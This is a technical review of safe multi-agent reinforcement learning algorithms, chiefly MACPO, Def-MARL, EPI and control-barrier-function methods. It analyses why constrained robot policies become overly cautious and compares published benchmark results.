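With a budget of 20, the task term dominates for every safe route, so the robot clips the obstacle. At 21.5 it takes the narrow route past the obstacle. This is the smallest budget that gives a value of zero or less, so it solves the original problem. At 30 the safety term dominates for the narrow route, so the robot takes the detour for clearance it doesn't need, and at 100 it never sets off.

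An epigraph method with too large a budget can therefore be as conservative as the MACPO robots in Formation, without a trust region causing it.

The budget shrinks as the robot incurs task cost. In this example, the first step has a task cost of 2, which leaves 19.5, or about 19.7 after adjusting for the discount factor. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, z is subtracted from the task cost rather than multiplied by anything, so a large z does not inflate the gradients. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason for steadier training.

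### Def-MARL: each agent finds its own budget

Zhang and colleagues' method, Def-MARL, trains policies that work for a range of budgets. Each training episode starts with a random budget z, which the policy receives as an extra input.

After training, the agents have to find the right z themselves. Checking the task cost directly would take a critic that sees the whole team, which they no longer have. Zhang and colleagues prove that each agent can instead use its own prediction of danger, as long as no two budgets lead to the same task cost:

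$$z_i = \min\{z : V_i^h(o_i;\, \pi(\cdot, z)) \le 0\}, \qquad z = \max_i z_i$$

Here $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes and $V_i^h$ is its predicted worst violation. Each agent finds the smallest budget that keeps it safe, and the team adopts the largest of these. If three robots need budgets of 15, 22 and 30, all three use 30, because a smaller one would leave the third robot unsafe.

In most of the experiments, the agents skipped the sharing step and used their own budgets. This removes the guarantee of an optimal solution but made little difference in practice. Across six tasks, 97.9% to 99.0% of agents stayed safe without sharing, compared with 96.9% to 99.0% with it.

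The predictions can be wrong, so Def-MARL adds a safety margin. It shifts h by 0.5 away from zero on both sides of the boundary and requires the predicted worst value to be below −0.4 instead of 0. On the Line task, removing this margin cut the share of safe agents from 98.6% to 93.4% and lowered the task cost from 0.117 to 0.102.

### How Def-MARL performed

Zhang and colleagues tested Def-MARL on eight tasks. Six involve round agents on a plane, including versions of Formation, Line, Target and Corridor, mostly with three agents and three obstacles. In the other two, several agents control the joints of running robots that must not hit a moving wall. They compared Def-MARL with a method that applies a fixed penalty to violations, tested at three penalty strengths, and with MAPPO-Lagrangian under several settings.

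The starting value of MAPPO-Lagrangian's multiplier is unclear, but Zhang and colleagues take it to be 0.78. They also report that the official code uses a multiplier learning rate of only 0.0000001. At that rate the multiplier hardly changes, so its starting value largely determines how cautious the agents are.

Def-MARL came closest to combining low task cost with full safety on all eight tasks, using the same main settings throughout. Zhang and colleagues say it matched the safety of the most conservative methods and the performance of the most aggressive ones. Their plots support this, though they trained each method with only three random seeds.

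In Corridor, three agents have to pass through a narrow gap and cover three goals. Def-MARL's agents covered all three. The two comparison methods left one agent behind when they used a weak penalty or a starting multiplier of 1. With the strongest penalty or a starting multiplier of 5, their agents ignored the goals and attended only to safety. This resembles the retreat that Wang and colleagues saw in MACPO, but neither comparison method has a constrained trust-region step, so a heavy enough weight on safety evidently can make agents abandon their task even without one.

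Zhang and colleagues left MACPO out of their experiments because earlier work had found it similar to MAPPO-Lagrangian but much slower. Their results therefore can't show whether MACPO would have been more conservative.

Def-MARL is designed for zero violations but does not achieve this. In Formation, 98.3% of agents stayed safe. With three agents per episode, between 1.7% and 5.1% of episodes included a violation.

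The researchers also varied the largest budget used in training on the Spread task, where agents have to cover a set of goals.

| Largest training budget, relative to the default | Safe agents | Task cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 93.8% | 0.152 |
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 0.155 |
| 1 | 99.0% | 0.162 |
| 1.5 | 99.0% | 0.165 |
| 2 | 99.0% | 0.228 |

Doubling the range raised the task cost by 41% without making the agents any safer, so the added caution was excessive. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training examples near the right budget. Results varied widely within each setting, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but a 50% error in the range did little harm.

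On real hardware, three small drones had to get through a corridor and cover goals on the far side. Def-MARL's drones succeeded in all 16 runs by learning to cross one at a time. The comparison was with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a few steps ahead using a model of the drones. When each drone planned for itself, this succeeded in 62.5% of runs. A central planner never succeeded until the researchers told it which drone should go to which goal, after which it managed 87.5%. (A method that failed 17% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of 16 successes in a row.)

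### Computing z during training

Wang and colleagues argue that sampling the budget z at random adds noise to training, because the same state requires different actions under different values of z. Def-MARL's agents also have to search for z at every step after training, which may be too slow for real-time control.

Their method, EPI, calculates the budget during training. It uses one critic for future task cost, $V^{ret}$, and another for the worst future violation, $V^{cons}$. Neither takes z as an input. The right budget is then

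$$z^* = \min\{z : \max\{V^{cons}(x),\; V^{ret}(x) - z\} \le 0\}$$

If the predicted worst violation is zero or less, z* is the predicted task cost. If it is positive, no budget can satisfy the condition, and EPI uses the largest value allowed, which was 10 in the particle tasks. In effect, the policy reduces danger in states where the critic predicts a violation and pursues the task in all other states. The policy does not need z, so no search for z is required after training.

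Wang and colleagues tracked this during training on Target. After 1,000 episodes, the robots often reached unsafe states and z* stayed at its maximum, so they were learning only to be safe. By 12,000 episodes, z* dropped for part of each run. By 23,000 episodes, the whole path was safe, and z* fell steadily as the robots approached their targets.

MACPO's recovery steps also ignore reward, but they respond to average cost over whole episodes, whereas EPI can reduce danger in one state and pursue the task in another. EPI still depends on its critic, and if the critic wrongly predicts a violation on open ground, the robots will learn to avoid that ground too.

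Wang and colleagues tested wrong budgets on Formation and Line by shifting z* up or down by 20% or 50% of its maximum. Smaller budgets caused many more violations and only slightly lowered the task cost. Larger budgets reduced violations but raised the task cost, as in the worked example.

When compared on Formation, Line and Target, EPI earned more reward than a version with random budgets and varied less between training runs. EPPO, the rival that often got stuck in poor solutions in the EPI researchers' tests, is their adaptation of Def-MARL. Def-MARL itself did very well in its own researchers' tests, including on Formation. The tasks and training losses differed, so both results may be right, but the contrast shows how much worse a method can perform when another team adapts it as a baseline. This could also have affected the results for MACPO.

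### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* limits how fast an agent may approach danger. It assigns each state a number b, which is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. The simplest form of the rule is

$$\dot{b} \ge -\alpha\, b$$

Here $\dot{b}$ is the rate at which b changes and α is a positive constant. Suppose b is a robot's distance in metres from an obstacle, and α is 1 per second. The robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, and at up to half a metre per second when it is half a metre away. At the boundary it may not get any closer. A robot that starts 2 metres away and obeys the rule will still be at least about 0.1 metres from the obstacle after three seconds.

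The rule restricts only movement towards the boundary, so the robot can move freely along it or away from it. A smaller α makes the robot more cautious. With α = 0.2, the robot half a metre from the boundary could approach it at no more than 0.1 metres per second.

Because Formation's robots have momentum, they need a higher-order version of the rule that makes them brake in time.

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues) applies this idea to simulated traffic. A high-level policy chooses a skill for each car, such as cruising at a constant speed for a set distance. A low-level policy carries out the skill by solving a small optimisation problem at every step, with barrier constraints for nearby cars and the road edge. Training adjusts the problem's settings, including how strict the barriers are.

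The comparison covers HMARL-CBF, MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and other methods on five road layouts. Success means a car reaches its destination safely. The published times are average episode lengths divided by the success rate, so the table shows them multiplied by that rate to give approximate episode lengths in steps.

| Layout | Success, MACPO | Success, HMARL-CBF | Episode length, MACPO | Episode length, HMARL-CBF |
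|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 32% | 99% | 170 | 163 |
| Intersection | 17% | 97% | 180 | 308 |
| Roundabout | 23% | 99% | 300 | 399 |
| Bottleneck | 16% | 99% | 214 | 239 |
| Tollgate | 0% | 99% | not given | 366 |

MACPO performed badly here, but probably not because it was too conservative. The simulation removes cars that crash, and MACPO's episodes were mostly shorter than HMARL-CBF's. If its cars had stopped somewhere safe and stayed there, the episodes would have been longer. MAPPO-Lagrangian succeeded even less often than MACPO on three of the five layouts.

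HMARL-CBF also had a large advantage because it started with an approximate model of how the cars move. Its cars almost always succeeded from the start of training, before they could have learned much. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced the barrier-based skills with ones that had no safety constraints, success fell to 14% at the intersection and zero everywhere else. Choosing skills at random reduced success much less, to between 65% and 94%. Most of the safety therefore came from the low-level controller and its barriers.

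### Barriers can be too cautious as well

A barrier works only as well as the function that defines it. In HMARL-CBF, the researchers specify what counts as safe, but other methods learn the barrier from data. The conservative CBF method that Wang and colleagues tested is a learned one, based on the DGPPO algorithm.

Errors in a learned barrier's gradient can cause such caution. Suppose a robot is half a metre from an obstacle and α is 1, so it should be able to approach at half a metre per second. If the network has learned the right value of b but a gradient twice as steep as it should be, the rule allows only a quarter of a metre per second. If the gradient also points partly sideways, the rule will restrict harmless movement along the obstacle. But a gradient half as steep as it should be would let the robot approach at one metre per second, which is unsafe.

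In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a policy without safety constraints, freeze it, and then train a second network to correct its actions near danger. They warn that if the frozen policy keeps steering agents toward danger, the corrections can become so frequent that the agents become overly cautious or block one another in narrow passages.

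Their tests also give some independent evidence that MACPO can be too cautious. Agents had to cover a set of landmarks without colliding or leaving the area.

| Method | Landmarks reached | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (no safety limit) | 84.8% | 31.2% |
| Deng and colleagues' method | 82.9% | 3.3% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 80.9% | 8.4% |
| MACPO | 72.7% | 2.3% |

MACPO's agents reached a share of landmarks about 10 percentage points lower than agents with the barrier. Their violation rate was also lower, but the difference is well within the variation between results. However, Deng and colleagues define the violation rate as one minus the share of landmarks reached, which would make MACPO's rate 27%. The table must use some other measure, which they don't specify.

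MACPO also had less information to learn from in this test. It received a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, while the barrier network learned from the corrections an exact solver would have made in each state.

### What these methods need

MACPO needs only a number from the environment that measures how much harm an agent has just done. A bump sensor can provide that number, and the agent doesn't have to know how close it came to a collision. The epigraph methods and barriers generally need a signed value that also measures how safe a safe state is. This value is easy to calculate for round robots in a simulation, but harder for a requirement such as not startling pedestrians.

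Most methods that constrain states also need a model of how the environment responds to an agent's actions. HMARL-CBF starts with a model of the vehicle and assumes that each safety constraint holds when it first applies. EPI learns its model from experience. Def-MARL needs no model, but its theory assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, with no noise or communication delays. When Wang and colleagues added strong random disturbances to EPI's tasks, some of its policies became unstable or failed.

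A limit on total cost remains the better choice for harm that builds up, such as motor wear. No single state violates such a limit, so to enforce it with a state-wise constraint, the state would have to include the running total.

In the Formation experiment, Wang and colleagues recorded both the collision cost and a signed measure of danger. The signed measure rises by 10 per unit of overlap with an obstacle and falls by 0.25 per unit of clearance. EPI's theory requires a continuous measure, while MACPO's usual cost is never negative, but the paper doesn't specify which measure each method learned from. If they learned from different ones, some of EPI's advantage over MACPO may have come from better information about the obstacles.

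## What could make agents avoid safe ground

Wang and colleagues attribute the retreat in Formation to MACPO's trust-region update, but at least five mechanisms could make robots avoid safe ground. The size of the trust region is central to only one of them, a cycle of recovery steps and small updates. Experiments with other algorithms support that mechanism and give weaker support to a second, lasting errors in the cost critic. The other three are inferred from how MACPO works or how the task is set up. No study appears to have tested any of the five directly on MACPO.

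### Exploration noise

During training, a MACPO robot picks each action at random from a distribution around the action it currently favours. This randomness lets it discover better actions but prevents it from steering exactly.

Suppose a robot touches an obstacle when their centres are 0.3 apart, and noise scatters the robot around its intended path with a standard deviation of 0.1. If it may clip the obstacle on at most 1% of passes, it has to aim to pass the obstacle's centre at a distance of at least

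$$0.3 + 2.33 \times 0.1 \approx 0.53$$

because a normally distributed error exceeds 2.33 standard deviations in a given direction 1% of the time.

If two such obstacles have their centres 1.0 apart, the middle of the gap is 0.5 from each centre, so the gap is closed to this robot. Without noise, the robot would fit through with 0.2 to spare on each side. With noise, it would hit one of the obstacles on about 4.6% of passes even if it aimed for the exact middle.

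Avoiding the gap is therefore correct for the noisy training policy. It becomes unnecessary when the noise is switched off after training, but by then the robot has learned another route or none at all. Robots also need extra room around each other. If two robots touch at a distance of 0.3 and both have this much noise, they need to aim to stay about 0.63 apart.

Formation's robots control their acceleration, so their position errors build up over time. With steps of 0.1 units of time and random acceleration errors with a standard deviation of 0.6, the position error is about 0.1 after ten steps and 0.3 after twenty, ignoring drag and any correction by the robot. A policy that corrects its course well needs much less clearance.

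The trust region would still let a robot become more precise. If MACPO learns the width of the noise as well as the favoured action, a KL radius of 0.0065 lets it narrow the noise on both axes by about 5% per update. The gap opens once position noise falls to about 0.078, which would take roughly five updates. However, KL divergence measures a shift in the favoured action relative to the noise, so a robot with half the noise can shift its favoured action only half as far per update.

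Noise can explain why robots stop short of a gap or take a long way round, but not why they would back into a corner, since a robot already well clear of the obstacles gains almost no safety by moving further away.

### Cost predictions that never get corrected

A robot that overestimates the danger of a place stays away and so collects no data that could reveal the mistake, whereas a robot that underestimates it goes there and learns from the consequences.

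Suppose a robot makes contact on 5% of its trips through a passage, and the cost limit allows 10%. The robot has a 23% chance of at least one contact in its first five trips, which would put the observed rate at 20% or more. If it then stopped using the passage, it would never find out that the passage was safe enough.

MACPO is vulnerable to this because it trains on data from the current policy. Once the robots stop entering the area around an obstacle, new batches contain no data from there. The cost critic still produces predictions for that area, but they depend on old training and on how the network extrapolates.

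McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied a similar failure in GuardedMaze, a grid with two routes to a goal. A guard sometimes appears on the short route and greatly raises its cost. The cost limit is 5.

| Route | Cost without guard | Cost with guard | Average cost (15% chance of guard) | Average cost in worst 5% of episodes |
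|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 20 | 4.7 | 20 |
| Long | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

They tested WCSAC, a single-agent method that applies the limit to the worst 5% of episodes. It should choose the long route, but some of its agents took neither. This was a costly failure. Agents lose 1 point per step for the first 32 steps and earn 16 for reaching the goal, so an agent that never arrives scores at least 16 less than one that does. (This ignores a bonus of 1 point in the upper right corner. The researchers added it to encourage agents to explore the long route, after agents in early experiments got stuck in that corner.)

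WCSAC found the long route in 6 of 10 training runs when the chance of a guard was 15%, and in 3 of 10 when it was 10%. McCarthy and colleagues reason that the agents overestimated the cost of the long route, but do not report measurements of the agents' cost predictions.

The proposed remedy, ORAC, keeps WCSAC's training updates but changes how the agent explores. It trains several cost critics and makes its cost estimate more optimistic the more they disagree. Suppose two critics predict costs of 4 and 8 for a route. Their mean of 6 is over the limit, but ORAC subtracts twice their standard deviation of 2, and the resulting estimate of 2 makes the route look worth trying. ORAC found the long route in all 10 runs when the chance of a guard was higher and in 8 of 10 when it was lower.

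Across both settings, ORAC succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and WCSAC in 9 of 20, a difference that chance would rarely produce. This is good evidence that too little exploration caused the failures, but weaker evidence that cost predictions did, because ORAC is also optimistic about reward. WCSAC uses a Lagrange multiplier and has no constrained trust-region step, so agents can end up avoiding every route even without such a step.

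Poor exploration may matter less in Formation, which rewards robots for every bit of progress towards their targets. In PointGoal1, a Safety-Gymnasium task that also rewards progress towards a goal, ORAC earned only 1% to 2% more reward than WCSAC, at about the same safety cost.

A team of agents can also be cautious and still explore unknown ground. *Near-Optimal Multi-Agent Learning for Safe Coverage Control* (Prajapat, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drones that have to observe as many gorilla nests as possible while avoiding extreme weather. Drones that never leave the area they know to be safe observe few nests.

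The SafeMAC method keeps track of which places are almost certainly safe and which might be. It may choose a goal that only might be safe, but the drones stay on ground that is almost certainly safe and take measurements there until they can tell whether the goal is safe. If a drone measures a safety margin of at least 0.6, and the margin can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, everywhere within 0.3 units must also be safe. In tests, SafeMAC found better solutions than methods that did not actively explore the safe area.

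MACPO can't do this when the cost is either 0 or 10, because a robot can then find an obstacle's edge only by touching it.

### Outdated information about teammates

MACPO's cost estimates ignore the changes that teammates have just made. Suppose two robots use the same passage and often collide there. Robot 1 updates first and learns to take another route. MACPO then estimates robot 2's cost as if robot 1 were still using the passage, so robot 2 may learn to avoid it too, even though it is now safe.

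This error should normally last one round, because the next batch of data includes robot 1's new behaviour. It could last longer if both robots left the passage completely, since neither would collect data showing it was clear.

The mistake can also hide a real danger. The lemma of Gu and colleagues is meant to bound how much teammates' updates can raise an agent's cost, but it does not hold in every case. Suppose nothing robot 2 does affects its own safety, and robot 1 decides whether to push it into an obstacle. All of robot 2's cost advantages are then zero, because they compare only its own actions. This makes both the surrogate and the coefficient ν zero, so the lemma implies that robot 2's cost can't rise, even though it does rise if robot 1's new policy pushes more often. Even the idealised version of MACPO could therefore exceed a cost limit, and in the practical version robot 2 might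 take recovery steps for a danger it can't control.

IsCPO, a related method described in *SafeDiSTL*, lets later agents account for how earlier agents' updates affect a shared cost. Adding this adjustment to MACPO would show how much its outdated cost estimates matter. Some versions of MACPO may already include it, because *SafeDiSTL* describes MACPO as accounting for earlier updates in both the reward and cost estimates, unlike the original definition.

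A cost shared by the whole team creates another problem. *SafeDiSTL* gives the example of three robots carrying a payload towards an obstacle, where one should push sideways while the others keep pushing forwards. If all three receive the same cost for a collision, their corrections conflict and the team stalls. In the paper's transport experiments, which used a shared cost, MACPO never delivered the payload and kept it clear of obstacles in only 7.5% to 9.1% of episodes. A team can therefore fail at its task without becoming safe, although the experiments don't show that the shared cost caused MACPO's failure.

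Wang and colleagues define the obstacle cost separately for each robot, but they do not specify whether MACPO received separate costs or a team total. With a team total, a robot on open ground would incur a cost whenever a teammate hit something. Its cost critic could then correctly predict high costs in places that were safe for that robot.

### Recovery steps and small updates

Kanwar and colleagues blamed recovery steps for trapping CPO's robots in safe areas under a cost limit of zero. MACPO takes the same kind of steps, so this explanation has the best experimental support of the five, though the evidence comes only from single-agent tasks.

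At its limit, the two-weight robot from the worked update gains 0.020 of reward in an ordinary update and loses 0.100 in a recovery step, so it loses reward overall if more than one update in six is a recovery step. Suppose the limit is zero and each batch has 16 episodes. One contact with a cost of 10 adds about 0.6 to the average cost, far more than the 0.1 that one update can remove, so it triggers recovery. A contact in about 1.1% of episodes is therefore enough to make the robot lose reward overall.

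Contacts become rarer as the robot backs away, so in this simple model it should settle where about 1% of episodes include one, which is a large distance away but not all the way into a corner.

The recovery formula scales every step to the full size of the trust region, though the line search may then shorten it. Doubling or halving the cost gradient therefore does not change the step. Far from any obstacle, a robot's actions have little effect on its cost, so chance largely determines the estimated gradient. One unlucky contact could then cause a full-length step in a nearly arbitrary direction and undo some of what the robot had learned about steering.

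Small updates can also trap a robot that is not taking recovery steps. If the robot's target is 1 unit beyond the middle of the closed gap from the noise example, the robot can get within 1.18 units of the target before the risk becomes too high. It has to back away to 1.65 units from the target before it can go round either obstacle. A policy that only begins this detour earns less reward than one that stays put, because reward falls with distance from the target. A policy that completed the detour would earn more, but it may lie far outside the trust region.

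A larger KL radius might not free the robot. MACPO computes its update direction from the slope of reward and cost at the current policy, and that slope points towards the blocked gap regardless of step size. Other methods that improve a policy gradually can get stuck in the same way.

### A cost that keeps falling with distance

The last possible cause is in the task rather than in MACPO. Besides a collision cost of 0 or 10, Wang and colleagues record a continuous cost. For each obstacle, this cost rises by 10 per unit of overlap and falls by 0.25 per unit of clearance. The table adds up both costs over 50 steps with two obstacles, without discounting.

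| Behaviour | 0-or-10 cost | Continuous cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stays 1 unit clear of both obstacles | 0 | −25 |
| Stays 3 units clear of both obstacles | 0 | −75 |
| Overlaps one obstacle by 0.1 for 12 steps, otherwise stays 1 unit clear of both | 120 | −7 |

(The last figure ignores the second obstacle during the overlap.)

Moving from 1 unit clear of the obstacles to 3 lowers a robot's total by 50 under the continuous cost, but makes no difference under the 0-or-10 cost. Under the continuous cost, a recovery step would therefore push the robot away from the obstacles even if it was already safe. If the obstacles are near the middle of a bounded area, the furthest place from them is a corner. This mechanism leads more directly to the behaviour in the pictures than any of the others.

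The original MACPO tasks give no such incentive. According to Gu and colleagues' documentation, one walking robot moves through a corridor 9 metres wide and incurs a cost within 1.8 metres of either wall. This leaves a lane 5.4 metres wide in which every position is equally safe, as long as the robot stays upright.

This explanation faces a serious objection. Under a limit of zero or more, the robot in the last row would comply despite spending 12 steps inside an obstacle, because its negative costs elsewhere cancel out the collision. Its slack would be at least 7, so it would not take a recovery step. Training on the continuous cost alone should then have made MACPO unsafe, but Wang and colleagues found that it was good at avoiding violations.

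This cost could drive robots into corners only if something kept triggering recovery steps. The limit might have been well below zero, or the program might have used the 0-or-10 cost to detect violations and the continuous cost to choose the direction of the update. MACPO may also never have received the continuous cost. The public code from Wang and colleagues should show which explanation is right, so it is the first thing to check.

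### Experiments that would separate the causes

If the code does not settle the matter, researchers could retrain MACPO on Formation and change one thing at a time.

| Change | Mechanism it tests | Result that would support the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the KL radius | Small updates | Robots reach their targets |
| Raise the cost limit from zero to a small positive value | Recovery steps | Recovery steps become rare and the retreat ends |
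| Reduce the noise in the robots' actions | Exploration noise | Robots start to use narrow gaps |
| Start some episodes close to obstacles | Cost critic error | Predicted costs fall and robots return to safe ground |
| Include teammates' updates in the cost estimate | Outdated information | Robots stop leaving passages that teammates have already cleared |
| Swap the continuous cost for the 0-or-10 cost, or the reverse | Cost signal | Robots retreat only with the continuous cost |

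Another useful run would set the cost limit so high that it never affects an update. If the robots still failed to reach their targets, neither the constraint nor recovery steps could be the cause, and the robots might need more training. Runs with different KL radii should continue until performance levels off, because a small radius slows learning even when it has no effect on the final policy.

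The noise has to be lower during training as well as in the final test. A robot that has learned to stay in a corner will probably stay there when the noise is switched off.

The causes may also combine. For example, noise might close a gap, and the lack of data from the gap might then keep the cost critic's predictions too high. Changing one setting at a time could miss this interaction, so it would help to measure the critic's error directly.

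To do this, researchers could place a robot at many points on the plane, run the trained policy repeatedly from each, and compare the average cost with the critic's prediction. They should run the policy both with and without noise, because even a perfect critic predicts some cost near an obstacle if noise could push the robot into it. Suppose the critic predicts a cost of 2.0 at one point, and the measured cost is 0.5 with noise and 0 without it. Noise accounts for 0.5 of the prediction, and the other 1.5 is error. With 100 starting points and 200 episodes from each, one such map would take a million simulation steps, fewer than the 1.5 million that Wang and colleagues used for a single training run.

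## What multi-agent comparisons show about lost performance

Avoiding safe regions is a problem only if an equally safe method would earn more reward. In most published comparisons, MACPO earns less reward than its best rival, but it often exceeds its cost limit too, which caution can't explain. The best evidence of reward lost at equal safety comes from the developers' own comparison of MACPO with their other algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, which generally earned more reward while keeping costs about as low.

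Three later studies tested MACPO under other conditions. *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used the same kinds of robot with looser limits. *Safety-Gymnasium* used tasks with a speed limit. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) had separate agents navigate among obstacles, but did not test MAPPO-Lagrangian.

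| Study | Tasks | Agents | Cost limit | Basis of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Walking and running near walls or moving obstacles; two arms fitting a peg into a hole | 2 to 6 on the walking and running robots | 0.2 to 10; 30 for the arms | 5 seeds |
| Zhao and colleagues | The same walking and running robots; two robot hands | 2 to 8 on the walking and running robots | 25 to 80; 15 and 110 for the hands | 5 seeds |
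| *Safety-Gymnasium* | Eight speed-limit tasks | 2 to 6 | 25 | Several seeds |
| Du and colleagues | Reaching goals among obstacles | 3, 6 or 9 | 1 per agent | 100 test episodes |

In the walking and running tasks, the agents control parts of one body. For example, one agent might control a four-legged robot's front legs and another its back legs. These agents can't retreat to separate corners as the agents in Formation did, so the tasks are better for measuring lost reward than for reproducing that behavior.

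### Walking robots under tight limits

Gu and colleagues set very strict cost limits. An Ant robot incurred a cost of 1 on every step when it was too close to a wall or had fallen over, and its limit was 0.2. Both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian still reduced costs to zero or nearly zero.

MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward. On the Ant tasks it even beat MAPPO, a similar algorithm with no safety limit. The cost signal may have helped by training the robots to stay upright, since falling over is both unsafe and bad for walking.

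Both methods had almost no cost, so they were about equally safe, and MACPO's lower reward was a real loss. But the trust region may not have caused it. MAPPO-Lagrangian made five passes over each batch of data, while MACPO took one step per agent, so MAPPO-Lagrangian may have learned more from the same experience. The size of the loss is also hard to judge because the results are shown as curves, without a table of final scores.

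MACPO had an advantage early in training, when its costs fell more steadily. At that stage, MAPPO-Lagrangian's five passes were sometimes too few to satisfy the limit.

### The same robots under looser limits

Zhao and colleagues chose their limits by running standard algorithms for a million steps and halving the resulting cost. This gave most Ant tasks a limit of 50, 250 times the original, and HalfCheetah a limit of 30, six times the original.

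Their method, MAFOCOPS, updates each agent in two stages. It first works out an ideal new policy without asking whether a neural network can represent it:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a) - \nu A_C(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

A and A_C are the reward and cost advantages. The penalty ν rises while the policy is over its cost limit and falls while it is under, and a larger λ makes the policy change less. The second stage trains the network towards this ideal policy in small gradient steps and stops once the average KL divergence reaches the radius δ. MAFOCOPS has no recovery step.

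Take an action with a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 0.4. In the main experiments λ was 2.2, so at ν = 1 this action becomes about 5% more likely. At ν = 1.3, the highest value allowed, it becomes about 1% less likely. (Both figures ignore the rescaling that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.)

All the safe methods stayed within their safety limits on the 13 walking and running tasks, and MAFOCOPS performed best overall. On HalfCheetah, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian reached about the same final reward as MAFOCOPS, but more slowly.

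MAFOCOPS also has a trust region, so its success suggests that a trust region need not reduce reward much. However, its KL radius was 0.0125, compared with 0.008 for MACPO. Step length grows with the square root of the radius, so MAFOCOPS could move about 25% further in each update, which may explain some of its advantage.

Two robots can also meet the same cost limit without being equally safe. Under a limit of 50, one might have a cost of 10 and the other 45. Zhao and colleagues found that raising the limit on three Ant tasks could improve MAFOCOPS's reward but made its costs fluctuate more. They did not vary the limit for MACPO, so it is unclear how much more reward MACPO would have gained by operating closer to its limit.

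MAPPO-Lagrangian had more difficulty with the robot-hand tasks, where it was slow to become safe. In one of them, two hands had to rotate objects around each other while one finger stayed within a set range of motion. MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost dropped suddenly during training, and its reward fell badly. MACPO's reward was more stable but ended lower than MAFOCOPS's.

### Robots with a speed limit

In the multi-agent tasks of *Safety-Gymnasium*, robots earn reward for moving forward and incur cost for going too fast. The table shows the final results under a cost limit of 25.

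| Robot (agents) | Reward, MACPO | Reward, MAPPO-Lagrangian | Cost, MACPO | Cost, MAPPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (2) | 2,169 | 2,423 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Ant (4) | 2,172 | 2,171 | 0.2 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah (6) | 1,831 | 1,439 | 9.3 | 0.6 |
| HalfCheetah (2) | 2,470 | 1,751 | 32.1 | 0.3 |
| Hopper (3) | 461 | 1,002 | 25.8 | 0 |
| Walker (2) | 714 | 1,619 | 30.2 | 0.3 |
| Humanoid (2) | 512 | 527 | 32.5 | 21.0 |
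| Swimmer (2) | −4 | 28 | 20.8 | 59.7 |

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both met the limit only on the first three tasks, where their average rewards were almost the same (2,057 and 2,011). On the six-agent HalfCheetah, MAPPO-Lagrangian was the overly conservative method. It used almost none of its allowance, and its reward was 391 lower than that of MACPO, which also met the limit.

On Hopper and Walker, MACPO earned less than half as much reward as MAPPO-Lagrangian and still exceeded the cost limit, though the excess on Hopper was small enough to be chance. On Swimmer, MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost was more than twice the limit. MACPO stayed within the limit but earned no reward. Since it used most of the permitted cost, poor control is a more likely explanation than excessive caution.

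Patel and Truong ran MACPO from the same software library, SafePO, with three seeds. On their speed-limit tasks, its best compliant policies earned an average reward of 738, compared with 1,593 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. The tasks they discuss are versions of Ant and HalfCheetah, and on the four such tasks in the table, MACPO earned 11% more than MAPPO-Lagrangian on average, though it broke the limit on one of them. MACPO was therefore competitive in one comparison and far behind in the other, although both used the same library and similar tasks. Differences in training length, seeds or scoring could all contribute.

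The paper's own method, Co2PO, combines a Lagrange multiplier with communication. Each agent predicts whether it is about to incur a cost. If the risk is high, it posts its position, its intentions and a signal about giving way to a shared board, which other agents read before they act.

Co2PO earned a reward of 1,709 on the speed-limit tasks, 7% more than MAPPO-Lagrangian, but its final cost was eight times as high (12.3 versus 1.5). Both costs are well below the usual limit of 25, so Co2PO may have earned some of the extra reward by using more of the allowed cost. MACPO earned less reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian and had a higher final cost (6.9).

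### Navigation among obstacles

Du and colleagues used a task more like Formation. Each agent had to reach its own goal in a square with as many obstacles as agents, and could average at most one collision per episode.

SS-MARL keeps MACPO's one-at-a-time updates, its cap on KL divergence and its recovery steps. It mainly changes the neural network, which treats the agents, obstacles and goals as points in a graph, passes messages between neighbouring points, and learns how much weight to give each message. The published costs appear to be totals for the team, so the table shows them divided by the number of agents.

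| Agents | Method | Team reward | Collisions per agent | Episodes in which all agents arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | SS-MARL | 2,606 | 0.7 | 100% |
| 3 | MACPO | 1,482 | 2.6 | 87% |
| 6 | SS-MARL | 4,892 | 0.7 | 93% |
| 6 | MACPO | −588 | 3.9 | 0% |
| 9 | SS-MARL | 3,622 | 0.8 | 3% |
| 9 | MACPO | −3,832 | 4.2 | 0% |

With three agents, MACPO's agents collided nearly four times as often as SS-MARL's and received 43% less reward, even though MACPO had information about the whole scene and SS-MARL's agents could observe and communicate only within a radius of 1. Since the two methods update policies in much the same way, differences between their networks probably explain most of the gap.

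SS-MARL also learned a version of Formation in which agents had to surround a landmark without hitting one another. Du and colleagues report good performance, with costs that stayed near or below the limit. This version counts only collisions between agents, so it doesn't repeat the test in which Wang and colleagues saw MACPO retreat. The result does show that agents can reach their places in a formation under a constrained trust-region update.

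The navigation results from earlier sections are mixed. MACPO seemed cautious in Deng and colleagues' landmark test, but it was both unsafe and unsuccessful in Ahmad and colleagues' traffic tests and *SafeDiSTL*'s transport task.

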